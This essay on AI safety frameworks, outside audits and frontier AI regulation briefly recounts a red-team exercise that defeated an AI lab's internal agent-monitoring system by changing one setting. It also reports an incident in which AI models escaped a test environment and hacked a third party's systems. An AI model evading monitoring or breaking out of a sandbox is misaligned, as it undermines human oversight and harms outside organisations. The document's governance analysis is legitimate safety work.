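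But a report can pass all three checks and still be wrong. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

The August report raised a subtler problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave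 a central estimate of just under two and said the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A reviewer working from a checklist would have had no reason to object to the public wording. Spotting the problem required access to the private report, and judging whether it mattered required expertise in AI research.

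### Objections to letting reviewers in

Companies have reasons to be reluctant about outside review. Reviewers may learn about security weaknesses or trade secrets, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They argue that companies can limit what reviewers see, log the files they open and keep the most sensitive material in supervised reading rooms. They add that reviewers may find security flaws the company can then fix, and that banks and cloud providers already accept outside security reviews.

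Reviews also cost money and staff time. Companies can save some of both by starting with a smaller review, appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and doing an internal review beforehand. Homewood and colleagues concede that the cost may still be too high for small AI companies, since part of it stays the same however small the review is.

False assurance is a more serious worry. A reviewer who wants to keep a large client may be too generous, and a favourable but mistaken result could be worse than no review because people would rely on it. Homewood and colleagues point out that reviewers also have reputations to protect. They advise companies to give reviewers enough information and to avoid hiring anyone who also sells them consulting or model evaluations. That advice is hard to reconcile with their suggestion of using AI evaluation firms, whose usual business is evaluating models.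 Because few firms are qualified, a company may have to choose between a reviewer who understands the technology and one with no other ties to the company.

Employees may also withhold information from reviewers because they fear retaliation, worry about breaching confidentiality agreements or stand to gain financially from a model's release. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a clear explanation of what staff may tell reviewers. These measures should reduce fear but do little about the financial incentive. Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance, which would have to be large to compete with the value of an employee's shares.

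Most of these replies rely on experience in other industries, which is reasonable evidence that companies can control leaks and costs. It is weaker evidence that reviewers will reach the right answer, because reviewers of AI safety frameworks have no equivalent of the settled accounting standards that financial auditors use.

### What a reviewer could build on

Outside reviewers would have an easier job if the company had already checked its own risk management. Schuett has also written about internal audit, in which an independent team inside the company examines how it manages risk. Homewood and colleagues treat this as a complement to outside review, since internal auditors know the company better but are less independent of it. But in SaferAI's study, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, so many outside reviewers would have little internal audit work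 to draw on.

A safety case would help outsiders assess adequacy. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. Schuett has co-written work on safety cases too. For Heron, the company might argue that the model cannot help a novice produce a pathogen, or that it can but the filters prevent misuse. A reviewer could then challenge the weakest step in the argument instead of reconstructing the company's reasoning from scattered documents.

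### Wider scope and deeper access

Two papers from 2026 go well beyond compliance reviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors both verify a company's claims and evaluate its practices against outside standards, which would combine a compliance review with much of an adequacy review. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Schuett is one of several dozen authors, and the paper notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

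Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information and less reliance on what the company tells the auditor. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. They also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, since a model or its safeguards can change within days.

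*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, with Schuett as last author) goes further on access, recommending that evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee who does similar work. It focuses on risks from AI agents that companies use internally, because these risks depend on permissions and monitoring systems that outsiders can't test through a public interface.

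METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. It called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

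A second assessment, at OpenAI in the summer, was less satisfactory. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site investigating how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to analyse that they had to leave substantial parts of it to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Working on site is of limited use if evaluators lack time, staff or access to the right systems.

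Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would control the text of their reports, companies would have only a narrow right to redact it, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. Sixteen months earlier, Homewood and colleagues had proposed an annual review as their most comprehensive option.

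They acknowledge that this exposes companies to legal and reputational harm, which companies can avoid by refusing assessments as long as these are voluntary. They answer that companies will largely have to accept the risk, because assessments that could never embarrass anyone would provide no assurance. That is right, but it conflicts with a protection they mention, a clause that lets a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. If companies could use this clause freely, the public would hear mostly about the assessments that went well.

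### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's next assessment at Anthropic was much larger. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access, explaining in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

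METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which bears directly on the threshold the company has had trouble defining. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. One index of benchmark results gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

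Anthropic's threshold is also a doubling, so METR's best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, with plausible values on both sides. Even after eleven weeks of unusually good access, the answer still required judgement. But the access meant that someone other than Anthropic saw the internal data and made that judgement, and that the public learned how uncertain the answer was.

The public could not see much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might speed up rival developers. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, say whether they depended on redacted material, and publish a table of the important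 evidence it could and could not discuss.

The reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors and might make the race more dangerous. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another evaluator might have read it differently, and outsiders cannot check. Anthropic's right to redact was also broader than the one Charnock and colleagues recommend, though a narrower right would probably still have covered this material. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audit reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. With technical help, either could check the evaluators' reasoning without revealing the details to competitors.

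## What regulation should add to voluntary frameworks

A company that delays a model to improve its safeguards bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose Heron's developer pauses for six months and its closest rival does not. The developer loses customers and perhaps staff, and the public soon faces much the same danger from the rival's model. Neither company wants to pause alone, even though both might be content to pause together. Anthropic gave this collective action problem as its main reason for rewriting its RSP, and Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real. Outside reviewers cannot solve it, because confirming that one company kept its promise to pause gives its rivals no reason to do the same.

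### Pausing together

Schuett had worked on this problem before. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers respond to each other's test results as well as their own. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If Heron fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
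4. Developers analyse the capability and put adequate safeguards in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme, which differ in what makes a developer pause. In the voluntary version, the only force is public pressure. In the contractual version, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the auditor-run version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who have all agreed to pause if any model fails. In the legal version, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if the tests reveal dangerous capabilities.

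Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, especially competition law. An agreement between rivals to hold back products looks much like a cartel's agreement to limit output, and concern for safety may not excuse it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work. An auditor would reduce direct contact between AI companies, but they would still have agreed to stop together. The legal version largely avoids this problem, because a company that obeys a statute has not made a deal with its rivals.

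The first practical obstacle is that the tests could be wrong, either halting much of the industry over a false alarm or missing a real danger so that no one stops. Developers would also have to tell each other about their models, and doing so before deployment was the only practice in the 2023 expert survey that lacked majority support. Someone would then have to decide which work counts as related and check that every company had stopped it. The voluntary and contractual versions would also tend to miss the companies that most need to be covered, because those least worried about the risk are the least likely to join.

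### Why self-regulation falls short

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), which Schuett co-wrote with 23 others, describes self-regulation as an important first step but unlikely to provide enough protection. The paper gives three reasons why frontier AI may need its own regulation: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and models can spread quickly through theft, imitation or open release. The co-authors did not all necessarily endorse every claim.

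Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to support the development of safety standards, obtain information from developers and make sure that developers comply. A supervisory authority could name offenders publicly, fine them or, in extreme cases, bar them from the market. Because these penalties come after the offence, they also considered licences, which a developer would need before deploying a frontier model widely and perhaps before developing one. Licensing only deployment could be too late, because thieves can steal a model, or the company may use it internally, before its release. The United States already restricts some research in a similar way, by requiring special certification for experimental aircraft.

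But they would require licences only for the highest-risk activities, and thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. They also warned that premature rules could entrench poor practices and burden smaller companies. Regulators who know much less than the companies they oversee may also end up serving the industry's interests, a problem known as regulatory capture.

### Principles and rules

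In the handbook chapter *From Principles to Rules* (2024, revised 2025), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues ask how specific the legal requirements should be. A rule, such as "don't drive faster than 70 miles per hour", prescribes or prohibits particular behaviour. A principle, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", sets an aim and leaves people to decide how to meet it. Most regulation falls between the two.

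A rule lets a company know in advance whether it is complying, and a regulator can usually check cheaply. But to write one, policymakers must already know which behaviour reduces the risk, and the rule can become outdated quickly. Companies may also follow its wording while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars met emissions limits in laboratory tests but polluted far more on the road.

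Principles need fewer updates and encourage companies to find better safety methods. They also shift the work of identifying good practice to developers, who have most of the expertise. But principles leave companies less certain of their obligations, cost more to enforce and give regulators more room to be arbitrary. It may also be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulation start mainly with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers comply, and governments would urgently build expertise. The law would become more specific as best practices emerged. Regulators might require a safety case before each deployment and would need the power to correct inadequate practices. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

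Schuett and his co-authors think duties to disclose information can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. A duty to have a safety framework should be more abstract for now, since experts disagree about which safeguards each capability requires. Even so, they think legislation could be at least as specific as the Seoul commitments.

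American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, starting with detailed rules and becoming more principle-based from the 1990s, after the rules proved burdensome without preventing major accidents. But nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators start with less expertise than the companies, which makes it harder for them to write good rules and to supervise how companies apply principles.

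### One requirement written two ways

Testing for dangerous capabilities shows the difficulty. The law might set a principle that developers must use adequate methods to find out what their models can do, or a rule that prescribes 200 biology questions and prohibits the release of any model that answers more than 25% correctly.

Suppose Heron scores 22% on its own but 40% with a search engine and specialist software. If the rule doesn't cover such tools, the developer can release Heron lawfully, but a list of them may soon be out of date. Elicitation, the process of drawing out a model's hidden abilities, can also involve better prompts or further training. The best approach differs between models, and each developer knows its own models best. Schuett and colleagues would therefore keep even voluntary technical standards on testing fairly abstract for now.

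Under the principle, the developer could test Heron without tools, report 22% and call its method adequate. The regulator could object only if its staff knew a better test was possible.

Schuett and colleagues also describe a middle course, in which the law names the kinds of capability to test, requires independent third parties to take part, and states that the results should inform deployment decisions. Lawmakers could strengthen this by requiring developers to disclose how they tried to elicit each capability. A regulator would then at least know that Heron was tested without tools, and could ask why.

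### The demands on regulators

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their recommendations and accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if some of them are wrong. The most important is that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible, since a building inspector can spot a dangerous design without being able to design a good building.

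Judging frontier AI is difficult even for specialists, as METR found at Anthropic, and most regulators have less access and less experience with AI. Regulators could ask independent experts for help, as Schuett and colleagues suggest, but they would face the same shortage of qualified people as companies that commission reviews.

Regulators' lack of expertise is a reason to prefer principles, but principles also take more expertise to enforce than specific rules. A poorly staffed regulator can notice a missed reporting deadline but can't tell whether a company has reduced risk to an acceptable level, so in practice the company will decide, as it does under self-regulation. Regulators therefore need to build expertise before they rely on principles, or at least at the same time. Anderljung and colleagues suggest some protections against regulatory capture, including a waiting period before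 regulators can join companies they supervised, but these don't supply the missing expertise.

### How three laws use the frameworks

California, New York and the European Union have built company frameworks into law. The state laws place the main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and its Code of Practice describes one way for them to comply.

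| Law | What the company must write | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public framework covering thresholds, safeguards, security, governance and internal use, plus a report on each new frontier model | The attorney general enforces the law; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
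| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A similar public framework, plus reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| The EU's Code of Practice, under the AI Act | A framework with criteria for acceptable risk, plus a safety report before each model's release | The European Commission's AI Office | No penalty under the code itself, but fines under the Act of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market |

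SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, which gives legal force to something close to a compliance review. But it sets no limit on acceptable risk, so it lacks the main principle that Schuett and colleagues recommended. New York's legislature voted to prohibit the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban. The EU code comes closest to what Schuett and colleagues recommended. Companies that sign it must decide whether the risk is acceptable before they proceed, and the AI Office can challenge their reasoning, but they still write the criteria themselves. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

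The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Late amendments also limited which whistleblowers qualify for protection, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

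SB 53 also failed to cover the hack by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A likely reason is that the law treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and a stronger bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, called the omission a mistake.

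*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, including Schuett's co-author Sophie Williams, gives a more favourable account. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

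But Ziosi and colleagues also say that California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI, ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. These are large gaps in the "verify" half of the approach, and they support much of ARI's criticism. California's supply of experts is also uncertain. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic.

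### The incentive to promise less

If the law punishes companies for breaking their own promises, their safest course is to promise very little. A company could be punished for releasing Heron early if it had pledged to wait until two outside laboratories approved its filters, but not if it had said only that it "may consider" a delay. SB 53 rewards this kind of vague wording, though companies were already using it before the law.

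SB 53 limits the problem by listing the subjects a framework must cover, but a company can address each one in general terms. Regulators could set a minimum level of detail. Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make, and New York's new office can issue rules. California has less room to adapt its law. According to FPF's *California's SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft would have let the attorney general update key definitions, but under the final text the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

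Larger fines alone would not help. A $1 million penalty gives a company with more than $500 million in revenue little reason to either keep its promises or weaken them, and a much larger penalty would strengthen both incentives. Lawmakers should therefore settle the minimum content of frameworks before raising fines. They should also look at how easily companies can change their frameworks. SB 53 lets companies make changes, including dropping a pause commitment, if they publish the new version with their reasons within 30 days.

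In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations and kept the RSP as a separate, voluntary policy. This lets it set ambitious goals in the RSP without making each one a legal liability. But the duty to follow a published framework may not cover promises that appear only in the RSP, though SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The separation can also benefit the public, because the compliance framework covers cyber operations and radiological and nuclear risks, which version 3.0 of the RSP no longer mentions.

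### Rules for every company

The state laws do little about the collective action problem, since neither requires a company to stop when the risk is too high. Federal law could do more. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

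The proposals differ in how much they would require beforehand. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, much like the deployment licences that Anderljung and colleagues discussed in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit would directly address companies' fear of pausing while competitors continue. In California, the attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill that also includes "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

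Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic should push harder for regulation of this kind. If only collective action can keep the risk acceptable, and existing laws are too weak to produce that action, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that stronger laws are needed. They acknowledge that the company has taken some steps and that the political environment is difficult. Karnofsky replies that sufficient regulation does not look likely.

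That is a reason not to count on regulation, but it doesn't justify campaigning for it less. In its earlier policy, Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards because of a competitor, it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, but that law leaves each company to decide when to stop, so it cannot give Anthropic the assurance about its competitors that the company says it needs.
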